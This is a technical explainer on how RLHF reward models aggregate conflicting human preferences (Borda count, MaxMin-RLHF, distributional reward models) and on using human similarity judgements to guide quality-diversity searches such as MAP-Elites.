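The best-fitting reward gap is zero in all three cases. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no method can distinguish them from anonymous forced choices, because the data are identical. They also work out which extra questions would help. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and let $\mu$ be the average vote. If the same judge answers twice, giving $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, the amount of lasting disagreement between people is

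$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 Y_2] - \mu^2$$

The product is always 1 when judges form two firm camps, giving $\tau = 1$, while both the product and $\tau$ average zero when preferences are passing. Repeating a question cannot distinguish passing preferences from indifference, but offering a "neither" option can. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated votes. Real judges may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more decided than they are.

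Treating disagreement as indifference can lead to a worse choice. Suppose half of the users give joke A ten points and joke B none, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives joke C seven. Every comparison between two of these jokes splits 50/50, so all three get the same reward, as they would if everyone were indifferent and the choice didn't matter. But C averages seven points while A and B average five, so C is the best single choice. Finding out which joke each user likes would be better still.

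Reward models often fail to reflect disagreement among judges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that their reward models gave similar reward gaps to pairs that divided judges and pairs on which judges agreed, even when they trained the models on every vote instead of the majority verdict. A language model acting as judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. Training on such rewards pushes the policy toward one response about as strongly when the choice is a matter of taste as when that response is clearly better.

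### Three ways to answer a divided public

Once developers know that people disagree, they still have to decide what the model should say. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20% wider access to education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy to create jobs.

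A model could always give the majority answer, and ordinary training comes close. If the reward gaps match the logarithms of the survey shares and the four answers start out equally likely, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ recommends the minimum wage 99.996% of the time, so the views of the other 45% almost never appear.

Developers could instead adjust the entropy term in training so that, across all users, the model names each policy as often as people support it. But each user still sees only one answer, and the tenth of users who read that tax cuts are best may take this for the general opinion. As with tastes in jokes, answering at random also lowers the chance that users hear the view they hold, here from 55% to 37.5%. Developers must also choose whose proportions to use, since a survey in another country would give different shares. Dierking and colleagues propose that developers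 set the target shares themselves and maximise reward while staying close to them. They show that this changes how often each view appears but keeps the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give to the responses within each view.

The remaining option is to set out all four views in one response. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions acceptable in public debate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores it by coverage, the share of people's views that the response includes, and validity, the share of views in the response that people hold. A response with three of the four survey answers and two ideas that nobody supports has 75% coverage and 60% validity. Without the validity score, a model could do well by listing every idea it can produce.

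For a question of opinion, summarising the different views in one response informs each user best. A model could give the same four-part response every time, so a variety of views doesn't require a variety of outputs. This approach suits stories poorly, because someone who asks for one story has little use for four summaries. It also leaves open what a model should do when it has to choose. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models faced clinical dilemmas and discussed values on both sides, with an average coverage of 0.86, before recommending one course of action.

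Rewarding responses that include several perspectives requires a suitable judge. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark whose judge assessed whether a response read like the user's own answer. This often favoured responses that took one side, so the researchers instead had the judge assess whether a response contained at least one perspective that matched the user's.

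### How ordinary training counts votes

The claim that ordinary training gives the majority answer is only roughly true. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out exactly how a reward model combines conflicting votes. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was or which instructions they followed.

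They prove that the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count of a response is the share of judges who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The proof assumes plenty of data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any reward. At the best fit, the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

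$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the share of judges who prefer $a$ to $c$. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for $a$ if it meets every other response once, and the right side is the number it actually gets. If $r_a$ is higher than $r_b$, the model predicts more wins for $a$ than for $b$, both against each other and against every third response. So $a$ must also have more actual wins, and therefore a higher Borda count.

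The highest Borda count can go to a response that most judges would not choose. Suppose three of five judges rank the jokes A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Joke A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But everyone prefers B to C, so B has a Borda count of 70%, against 60% for A and 20% for C. The reward model puts B first, and training concentrates on it. This may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks B last. However, A would win if C were not among the comparisons. Judges can also manipulate the result. A's three supporters could make A win by falsely ranking B last.

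Borda count also ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Students from richer families would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose they make up 80% of users and lose one point when the chatbot mentions it, while each of the others gains ten. Mentioning the grant gains an average of 1.2 points per student, but students would vote against it by 80 to 20, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy would almost never mention it.

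No method can always recover average benefit from comparisons like these. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this, although they also show that the order comes out right if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the loss can be. They suppose that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with benefits between 0 and 1 multiplied by a factor $s$ that sets how reliably people choose what benefits them more. If each person makes one comparison, then for any method there are cases in which the best possible average benefit is at least

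$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

times what the method achieves. At $s = 5$, that is a factor of about 2.5. For large $s$, the worst case for RLHF without a KL limit is about twice as bad as this bound or worse, and with a limit it can grow exponentially in $s$. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against any other policy's, matches the bound for large $s$. In the example with five judges, it would choose A. These are worst cases, so they don't tell us how much an ordinary chatbot loses.

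### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that reward models should predict how much opinions differ. In distributional preference learning, the model gives each response a mean reward $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, so that a divisive response can have the same mean as a bland one but a larger spread. If the rewards follow normal distributions, the predicted share of judges who prefer A is

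$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the recorded votes as probable as possible. A second version replaces the normal curve with probabilities for a fixed list of reward levels.

They tested both on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They did not show the model which question the judges had answered. The responses explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for a model trained only on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The method therefore detected that information was missing from the combined data.

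The spread also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of such prompts. With the second version of the new method, the figure was 32.1% when the researchers compared mean rewards, but 13.4% when they compared rewards near the bottom of each range, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. A harmful answer scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so the bottom of its range is low. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a policy on them.

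A large spread does not prove that people firmly disagree. A gap of 1 between the means with a combined spread of 1 predicts an 84% vote, and so does a gap of 2 with a spread of 2, so the model has to infer the spread from inconsistencies across many pairs. Wavering judges can produce the same inconsistencies as judges who firmly disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues improved on this by using several votes for each pair, including ties and the strength of each preference. They measured how often a model rated a strongly divided pair as more divisive than one the judges agreed on, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary reward models scored 40% to 49%. The best new models scored 61.5% on MultiPref and 64.8% on HelpSteer2, which is still far from reliable.

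The ranges also don't show which people share a taste. Suppose a model tells two jokes, and half of the users love each joke while the other half hate it. If the same half loves both jokes, the other half gets nothing they like, whereas if each half loves a different joke, everyone gets one they like. Each joke has the same range of rewards in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires tracking how each person judged both jokes.

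### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate reward model to each group of judges. It first proves an "impossibility result" for a single reward. Suppose 80% of judges prefer A nine times out of ten, and the other 20% prefer B nine times out of ten. Together they choose A 74% of the time, which is 16 percentage points below the larger group's rate and 64 above the smaller group's. In general, the error for a group is proportional to the share of judges outside it and to how much their preferences differ from the group's. The theorem shows that, because of this error, a policy trained on the single reward must fall short of what would be best for the group.

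The theorem does not show that several rewards solve the problem. If two groups want incompatible answers, any single policy has to disappoint at least one of them, and MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single policy. What it changes is the compromise. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. At each step of training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

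Developers usually don't know the groups in advance, so the method finds them by alternating between two steps. It assigns each judge to the reward model that makes that judge's choices most probable, then refits each reward model to the choices of the judges assigned to it. The method requires several judgements from each person and a record of who made them.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method using GPT-4 as two groups of judges with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, accuracy rose to 71.6% for the majority and fell to 42% for the minority, worse than guessing. A policy trained on that reward beat the starting model in 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. The MaxMin policy won 57.5% and 60%,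 respectively. With only 50 test prompts, small differences mean little, but the minority's gain of 15 points is fairly large.

The groups were easy to find because the researchers created two with distinct tastes and told the algorithm to look for two. Some of the tastes were also compatible. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated judges wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A short positive review satisfies both groups, whereas no answer satisfies both sides of a disagreement about taxing the wealthy.

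Comparing groups is also difficult because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of the predicted votes but can change which group appears worst off. The votes therefore cannot determine what counts as an equally good result for different groups, so developers have to decide.

### A set of policies for unknown groups

Producing several policies avoids the need for one compromise. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, do this without knowing who belongs to which group or how many groups there are. Two of them, Ding and Spector, also worked on *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*. The method starts with a pool of random candidates, which can be policies or reward models, and uses a procedure called lexicase selection:

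1. Put the recorded comparisons in random order.
2. Take the first comparison and drop every candidate that ranks the pair the wrong way round, unless all of them do.
3. Continue down the list until one candidate remains or the comparisons run out, and keep a survivor.
4. Repeat with new random orders to fill the next pool, make small random changes to the candidates, and start again.

When two comparisons conflict, the one earlier in the list takes priority. Different orders therefore favour different groups, so the pool ends up with candidates for each group. The researchers prove that the best policy for each group is Pareto optimal, which here means that no other policy satisfies all the same comparisons and at least one more. The proof assumes error-free votes. With real votes, a careless answer near the top of the list could remove a good candidate.

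In a simulated grid world, an agent could reach its goal through either of two doors, and two groups of simulated judges preferred different doors. The method found a policy for each group, while repeated runs of a standard method found a good policy for only one. On the jailbreak test, a single reward model preferred harmful answers 25.1% of the time. Averaging the set of reward models lowered this to 17.6%, but also lowered helpfulness accuracy from 68.2% to 66.1%. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did not produce a set of language-model policies, so the method's main promise is untested for chatbots. A developer would also need a few judgements from each new user to choose a policy for them.

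### Recording who judged

All of these methods need each person's judgements, which developers have often thrown away. HelpSteer2, for example, originally gave only the average of its judges' scores. A later version gives each person's judgements, a practice that *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for. Even when every judgement is kept, small groups supply little data. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), the PRISM dataset has 1,303 judges, of whom 12 are Middle Eastern. At an average of about six judgements per person, those 12 would supply about 70.

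Demographic groups are also an imperfect guide to opinion. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that judges' demographics predicted their ratings well in a dataset on toxic language but poorly in one on the safety of chatbot responses, although judges disagreed a great deal in both. Grouping judges by how they vote avoids this problem but requires more votes from each judge.

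Judges can only express preferences among the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the votes cannot reveal this difference, however varied the judges are. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with responses from 21 models. In English, the models' responses matched the values of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four ordinary responses to a prompt, the set included one with traditional values 15% of the time on average. Asking for four responses with diverse values in a single prompt raised this to 60%.

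They used that approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that records each judge's country, age and gender. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same choice. Varied outputs thus help to reveal how judges differ.

Even if developers identify the groups perfectly, the policy they train for each one can still be narrow. Suppose two groups have different senses of humour, and each enjoys its own ten kinds of joke almost equally. A slight preference for one kind is enough to make a group's policy tell little else, so the two policies together might offer two kinds of joke where users would have enjoyed twenty. Sorting the judges into groups does not solve this, because developers can't tell from votes on quality which jokes are alike.

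## Asking people which outputs are alike

Developers have three main ways of asking people which jokes are alike. In a triplet question, a judge sees three jokes and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. In an equivalence question, the judge sees two jokes and says whether they are in effect the same. In a trait question, the judge rates a single joke on one trait, such as how dark the humour is.

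### What each question costs and reveals

| Question | Possible questions about 100 jokes | What the answers give | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet | 485,100 | Which jokes are closer together, without anyone naming the differences | Whether any two jokes are really the same |
| Equivalence | 4,950 | The number of different kinds | How far apart the kinds are |
| Trait | 100 per trait | A position on an axis with a known meaning | Every difference that nobody named |

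Developers put only a sample of these questions to people and train a predictor to fill in the rest. Trait questions take the least effort, and the answers can serve directly as diversity measures, but someone has to know beforehand which differences matter. In robotics, people often do. Researchers who want a walking robot to cope with damage, for example, look for gaits that differ in how much of the time each foot touches the ground. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diversity from Human Feedback* that even experts would struggle to define such a measure for a strategy game like StarCraft. Still, people can often judge likeness without a definition. Players who cooperate with AI partners in a game, for instance, can say which two partners behave alike. Ratings also bring back the problem that one judge may give a seven where another would give a five.

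Trait questions therefore suit cases where developers already know what should vary, such as whether the doctors in a set of pictures are men or women. Equivalence questions suit counting the kinds of output and removing duplicates. Triplets are the best choice when people can see differences that they can't name, and when a search depends on which outputs are near one another. Their main weakness is that the judge has to pick one of two outputs as more like the third, even if all three are near-copies or have nothing in common.

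Harder questions about the same three outputs can also get more information from judges. Three outputs have three distances between them, and a triplet question compares two of these. Asking for the odd one out identifies the shortest distance, because the other two outputs must be the closest pair. Wang, Xue and colleagues ask for both the most similar pair and the most different pair, which puts all three distances in order. A judge who guesses would be right half the time on the triplet question, a third of the time on the odd one out and a sixth of the time on the full order, so accuracy figures for the three questions are not comparable. *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (2020) has people pick the two reference images most similar to a query image, which ranks both choices above all the remaining images.

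### Turning triplets into a map

Ding and colleagues use triplets to place each output on a map where distance stands for difference. First, a feature extractor turns the output into a list of numbers. For pictures they use CLIP, a neural network trained on images and their captions, which produces 512 numbers. A linear projection then reduces these to two coordinates, each of which is a weighted sum of the features:

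$$z = W f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features for output $x$, $W$ is a table of weights, and $z$ is the output's position on the map. Each coordinate of $z$ is one diversity measure. The feature extractor stays fixed, so the judgements only have to determine the weights (1,024 of them for pictures).

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the triplet loss. If a judge says that output 1 is more like output 2 than output 3, the loss for that answer is

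$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two positions and $m$ is a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is 0.5, and two puns start out at a distance of 2 from each other while the first pun is at a distance of 1 from a slapstick joke. A judge who finds the two puns more alike would disagree with this map, and the loss is $0.5 + 2 - 1 = 1.5$. Training moves the puns together and the slapstick joke away. Once the distances are 0.8 and 1.6, the sum is $0.5 + 0.8 - 1.6 = -0.3$, so the loss is zero and this answer has no further effect on the weights.

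The margin prevents training from minimising the loss by putting every joke on the same point. Without it, such a map would have zero loss because all distances would be zero. With a margin of 0.5, the map has a loss of 0.5 for every triplet.

Rotating the map doesn't change the loss, which depends only on distances. When Ding and colleagues tested the method on a robot in a maze, the learned map was a rotated version of the maze. The axes are therefore unlabelled, and someone has to look at the outputs along each one to find out what it measures.

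Wang, Xue and colleagues, who published a first version of their method eight days before Ding and colleagues in October 2023, prefer a different loss. They use the Bradley–Terry model with similarity in place of reward. If $s_{12}$ and $s_{13}$ are the similarities of output 1 to outputs 2 and 3, the predicted chance that a judge finds output 2 closer is

$$P = \sigma\big(\lambda (s_{12} - s_{13})\big)$$

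where $\lambda$ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the choice. The two losses treat split votes differently. Taking one triplet on its own, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when $\lambda$ times the gap equals the logarithm of the odds, which is 0.41 for a 60/40 vote and 2.94 for a 95/5 vote. The triplet loss is lowest at a gap of exactly $m$ in both cases. It therefore records which answer won but not by how much, which matters if several people judge the same triplet.

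In tests on four simulated walking robots, the Bradley–Terry loss put all three distances in the right order 31% to 72% of the time, and the triplet loss 31% to 61%. The judge was a program that always gave the correct answer, so the advantage can't have come from handling split votes. Wang, Xue and colleagues attribute the advantage to optimising the ratio between similarities instead of their difference. They changed only the loss and left out Ding and colleagues' practice of collecting new judgements during the search, so they did not compare the two complete methods.

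### Why the map has few dimensions

Two coordinates are very few compared with the 512 that CLIP provides, but they keep the search practical. The search divides the map into cells and keeps the best output in each. Two axes with 20 divisions each make 400 cells, which a search could realistically fill, while ten such axes would make about ten trillion.

Ding and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, based on the information bottleneck principle. A good summary of an output should keep what is needed to predict the judges' answers and discard everything else. A summary of only two numbers has no room for details that don't help with that prediction, whereas a longer one could separate pictures by features that no judge cares about.

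However, a flat map can't represent some patterns of difference. Suppose there are four kinds of joke, each equally unlike the other three. At most three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance apart, so the map will show some of the kinds as closer than they are. Wang, Xue and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions made their predictions more accurate, but warn that too many would make the space hard for people to understand and to search. In Ding and colleagues' robot tasks, the real differences were positions on a plane, so two dimensions were exactly right. How many dimensions jokes or stories need is unknown.

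### How many judgements are needed

Ding and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that has ten joints. The search was meant to find a way to reach every point on a surface. A program answered the similarity questions by comparing where the arm's tip ended up. The search did better with more judgements, and its score closely followed how accurately the map predicted answers held back from training. They conclude that developers can check this accuracy during a run to see whether they have enough judgements. Their main experiments used 200 judgements for the maze and 1,000 for the arm, where the search tried about 100,000 positions.

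These numbers are probably too low for jokes or pictures, because the features in both tasks already contained the answer. For the arm, the features were the sines and cosines that give each segment's direction. The position of the tip is a weighted sum of these features, so a linear projection can reproduce it perfectly. For the maze, the features were the robot's position at every moment, and the true measure was its final position. Nobody has a list of features for jokes whose weighted sum would identify the kind of joke.

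Wang, Xue and colleagues trained a much larger network on recordings of the robots' movements and used 25,000 sets of three. They also tried 10,000 and 50,000 and found that too few sets led to poor predictions. They list the large number of questions as a limitation of their method.

In their results, methods that predicted similarity better led to better searches on average. But on one robot, the most accurate method got 56% of the orders right and a search score of about 850,000, while a simpler version got 35% right and scored about 1.37 million. Low accuracy on held-back answers is thus a useful sign of a bad map, but the most accurate of several maps isn't reliably the best.

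A few careless answers do little harm. When Ding and colleagues reversed 5% of the arm judgements at random, the total quality of the different solutions found during the search fell only from 72.5 to 72.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. It fell to 68.3 with 10% reversed and to 62.6 with 20%. The solutions kept at the end of the search suffered more, with their score falling from 56.4 to 35.4 when 20% were reversed. A faulty map makes the search discard solutions that are really different. The errors in this test were random, so they partly cancelled out, which would not happen if all the judges made the same mistake.

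### How far people agree

Programs made all the judgements in these robot experiments, so the results don't show whether people judge likeness consistently. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence on that. Fu and colleagues used an image generator to make 100,000 triplets of pictures, each triplet from a single short prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category. In up to ten rounds of voting, people chose which of two pictures was more like the third. The researchers dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed, and kept only those with at least six unanimous votes. The remaining 20,019 triplets, with an average of seven votes each, make up a dataset called NIGHTS.

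Agreement in NIGHTS is therefore 100% by design, and the informative figure is the share of triplets that were kept. If people had answered at random, at most about 3% of triplets would have reached six unanimous votes, so the 20% that did are good evidence of a shared sense of likeness. But agreement need not have been very high. If each vote had an 80% chance of going to the more popular picture, 21% of triplets would have been kept after seven votes. Fu and colleagues deliberately removed the other triplets because they wanted judgements that are quick, automatic and common to everyone. A map trained on NIGHTS thus learns only the differences that everyone sees the same way.

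Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, kept the disagreements. They collected about a million votes on 24,342 triplets of pictures, with pay set to average $10 an hour. Five people answered each question, picking the odd one out either overall or in a named respect, such as lighting or pose. They report an agreement rate of 67.5%, where guessing would give 33.3%. They calculated this rate by drawing two votes at random from the same five, sometimes comparing a vote with itself. Without those cases, two different people would agree about 59% of the time. The researchers chose triplets that were hard to judge, and people would agree more on ordinary ones, but naming the respect still doesn't remove disagreement.

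### Counting kinds

For text, the most widely used judgements of likeness are equivalence labels. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two responses as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses themselves, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100.

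The classifier agreed with 79% of the test labels according to the main text, and with 71% according to the appendix. With only 100 pairs, chance could move either figure by eight or nine points. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues don't report how often two people gave the same label, and they credit the labelling to one member of the team, so it is hard to tell whether the classifier's errors are mistakes or reasonable differences of opinion. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people agreed least about creative writing, so some of the disagreement may come from the question itself.

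To count kinds, the program takes the responses one at a time. It compares each with a randomly chosen member of every existing group, puts it in the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. The number of groups is the number of kinds. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the groups to score each response by the share of the other responses that differ from it. Suppose a model tells four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these two differs from two of the other three jokes and scores 2/3. The remaining two each differ from all the others and score 1.

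The count assumes that two outputs equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other, but people often judge otherwise. Joke B may be a version of joke A, and joke C a version of joke B, while A and C have little in common. If the jokes arrive in the order A, C, B, the program counts two groups. In the order A, B, C, it counts two if it compares C with A, or one if it compares C with B.

Mistakes by the classifier also add up, because each new response is compared with every existing group. If the classifier wrongly called two different responses the same 21% of the time, ten responses that were all different would form only 5.4 groups on average. Mistakes on clearly different responses must be rarer than this, since a base model scored 8.13 out of ten by this method in the comparison by Wang, Yang and colleagues. But counts still depend heavily on the error rate and become less reliable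 as the number of groups grows.

### Alike in what respect

Any two things are alike in some respects and different in others. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a painted cow statue and four other pictures that resemble it in different ways, such as the colour of the cow, its pose or the ground it stands on. It is unclear which of the four is most similar until someone says what to compare.

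Suppose the first joke is a pun about a penguin, the second a pun about a clock, and the third a slapstick story about a penguin. A judge who attends to technique will say the second is more like the first, and a judge who attends to subject will choose the third. If the judges divide evenly, the triplet loss is the same for any gap between $-m$ and $m$, so the vote gives training no guidance within that range, even though both groups noticed a real difference. A map with one axis for technique and another for subject would represent both groups' judgments, but the answers to a question about overall likeness don't show which axis each judge used.

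Unlike disagreements about taste, this problem can be solved fairly directly by naming the respect in the question. Judges then give one answer about subject and another about technique, and each set of answers can train its own measure. The number of judgements needed rises with the number of respects. In the data of Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, each triplet has more than ten respects on average, and five people judged each respect. Judges could answer "can't tell", and the researchers dropped a respect from the test data when three or more of the five did so.

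Someone has to choose which respects to name, and triplets were supposed to avoid that difficulty. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues had AI models propose the list for each triplet and acknowledge that the models may have missed some. For a new kind of output, a reasonable compromise is to start with open triplet questions, look at the outputs on which judges disagree, and ask about named respects from then on. Wang, Xue and colleagues leave differences between judges to future work, and their simulated judge does not model them.

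### When the outputs improve

A search usually begins with poor outputs, and the differences between them may not matter later. Among early attempts at jokes, the clearest difference could be whether they are jokes at all. Once every output is a joke, that axis no longer separates them, and the map may not show the differences between puns, satire and slapstick.

Ding and colleagues deal with this by collecting judgements in four equal batches, at the start of the search and after 10%, 25% and 50% of it. Each time, they take outputs from the current archive, ask which are alike, adjust the projection and move the existing outputs to their new places. For comparison, they also tested a fixed map, for which they collected the same total number of judgements at the start, on random outputs. On the robot arm, the search scored 72.5 with the updated map and 54.5 with the fixed one. A search that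 used the true measure scored 74.8.

The maze results were less clear. Updating the map raised the score from 35.6 to 42.0 when counting everything found during the search, but among the solutions kept at the end, the fixed map did about as well, with 23.7 against 22.5. Updating therefore helps the search find new solutions, but its effect on what the archive keeps is less certain. The updates also stop halfway through the search, on the assumption that the map has settled by then. An open-ended search should keep finding new kinds of output, so it might need judgements for as long as it runs.

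### Models in place of judges

Collecting judgements during a search requires people to be available while it runs. In their picture experiments, Ding and colleagues used 10,000 judgements, which would take one person about 14 hours at five seconds each. They collected these from DreamSim, a model that Fu and colleagues had trained on NIGHTS, instead of from people, so human judgements of likeness influenced the searches only through that model.

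DreamSim combines the embeddings of three existing image models and adjusts them with a form of the triplet loss. On NIGHTS triplets not used in training, it chose the same picture as people 96.2% of the time. The combined models already reached 90.8% before adjustment, so the human judgements corrected a measure of likeness that mostly matched people's choices. This is encouraging for areas with good embeddings, but the adjusted model may keep the faults of those embeddings.

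The 96.2% applies only to triplets on which people were unanimous. On the overall questions of Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, the figure was 65.1%. Part of the drop comes from having three options instead of two and from split votes, where no model can agree with everyone. When the questions specified the respect in which to compare outputs, DreamSim agreed with a random judge 50.5% of the time, because it gives the same answer whichever respect is specified. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can read the question, reached 58.4%, and a model trained on the new judgements reached 64.7%. Two people agreed with each other about 59% of the time. A model can exceed that rate by learning to give the most popular answer.

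The trained model needed fewer judgements than the researchers had collected. A slightly simpler version agreed with people 62.8% of the time when trained on a fifth of the data, compared with 64.1% when trained on all of it, and it stopped improving at about 60% of the data. The trained model still couldn't fully separate one kind of similarity from another. When asked to compare pictures by the number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things.

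A faulty model does more harm in a search than in a single comparison, because the search misses every difference the model doesn't detect. For the prompt "an image of urban downtown", Ding and colleagues' method produced day and night scenes, but little visible variety within each group. They think this is most likely because DreamSim doesn't detect differences between cityscapes. DreamSim was trained mostly on pictures of single categories and responds more to the foreground object than to the background, so a view without a main object may be particularly hard for it.

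DreamSim guided the search, and Ding and colleagues also used it to measure how varied the finished sets of pictures were. That measurement leaves out any difference DreamSim can't detect, and it may count differences that people don't notice. They had people compare the finished sets as well, which is the more trustworthy test.

For text, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a new classifier on the NoveltyBench labels so that it could handle longer responses, and used it to reward variety during training. A small team's judgements about which responses differ can therefore shape the output of models the team never saw. A developer who replaces human judges with a model still needs some new human judgements of the outputs that the search or training is currently producing, to find where the model's judgements differ from people's.

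## Searching for a collection of good and different outputs

Quality diversity (QD) methods use a map of which jokes are alike to guide a search for the best joke of each kind. They come from evolutionary computation, which improves solutions by changing them at random and keeping the changes that help. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, describe the goal as a collection that is as diverse as possible and in which every member performs as well as possible. They treat all regions of the map as equally important, so a QD method keeps searching for a better dark joke even if light ones score higher, when an ordinary optimiser would stop searching for dark jokes.

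### The best solution in each cell

The best-known QD method is MAP-Elites, short for multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it in detail. The user chooses a quality score and a few diversity measures, and divides the range of each measure into intervals. The intervals form a grid of cells, which is the archive. A program creates some random solutions, puts them in their cells, and then repeats four steps:

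1. Pick a stored solution at random.
2. Make a changed copy of it.
3. Compute the copy's quality and its diversity measures, which determine its cell.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the solution already there, which it then replaces. Otherwise, discard the copy.

How the program changes a solution depends on what the solution is. For a robot arm, it can add small random numbers to the joint angles. For text or code, a language model can write a new version. For example, OpenEvolve, a system that searches for better computer programs, shows a language model the chosen program together with some of the best programs so far and asks for a modified version (*GAE*, 2026).

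The program has to work by trial and error because nobody knows in advance which change leads to which cell. Mouret and Clune point out that MAP-Elites would be unnecessary if a search could move directly from cell to cell.

Suppose an archive for jokes has two measures, length and darkness, with two intervals each. A quality score between 0 and 1 gives the following values:

| | Light | Dark |
|---|---|---|
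| One-liner | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Longer joke | empty | 0.7 |

The QD score is the sum of the qualities in all filled cells:

$$\mathrm{QD\ score} = \sum_{c\ \mathrm{filled}} f(x_c)$$

where $x_c$ is the solution in cell $c$ and $f$ is its quality. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a solution. This archive has a QD score of $0.9 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.2$ and a coverage of 75%.

If the search now finds a dark one-liner with a quality of 0.8, it replaces the one with 0.6 and the QD score rises to 2.4. The best joke still scores 0.9, so someone who looked only at it would see no progress. A light one-liner with a quality of 0.85 would be better than either of the dark jokes, but the search would discard it because its cell already holds a joke with 0.9. A longer light joke with a quality of only 0.2 would fill the empty cell, raising the QD score to 2.6 and coverage to 100%.

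The QD score never falls during a run, as long as no quality score is negative and the measures stay the same, because a cell's contents are replaced only by something better. But a higher score isn't always what a user wants. Two perfect jokes that score 1 each and four mediocre ones that score 0.5 each both add up to 2, so researchers usually report coverage as well. Both numbers also depend on the grid. If an archive sorted jokes by number of letters, one joke told at many lengths could fill it.

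A cell can stay empty because no solution of that kind exists, as when no robot could physically have that combination of height and weight, or because the search failed to find one.

### Why a search keeps weak solutions

Even the joke with a quality of 0.2 is worth storing, because a changed copy of it may be a very good joke in another cell. A search that keeps only its best solutions would discard the original joke and never try changing it. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches aimed at one cell each.

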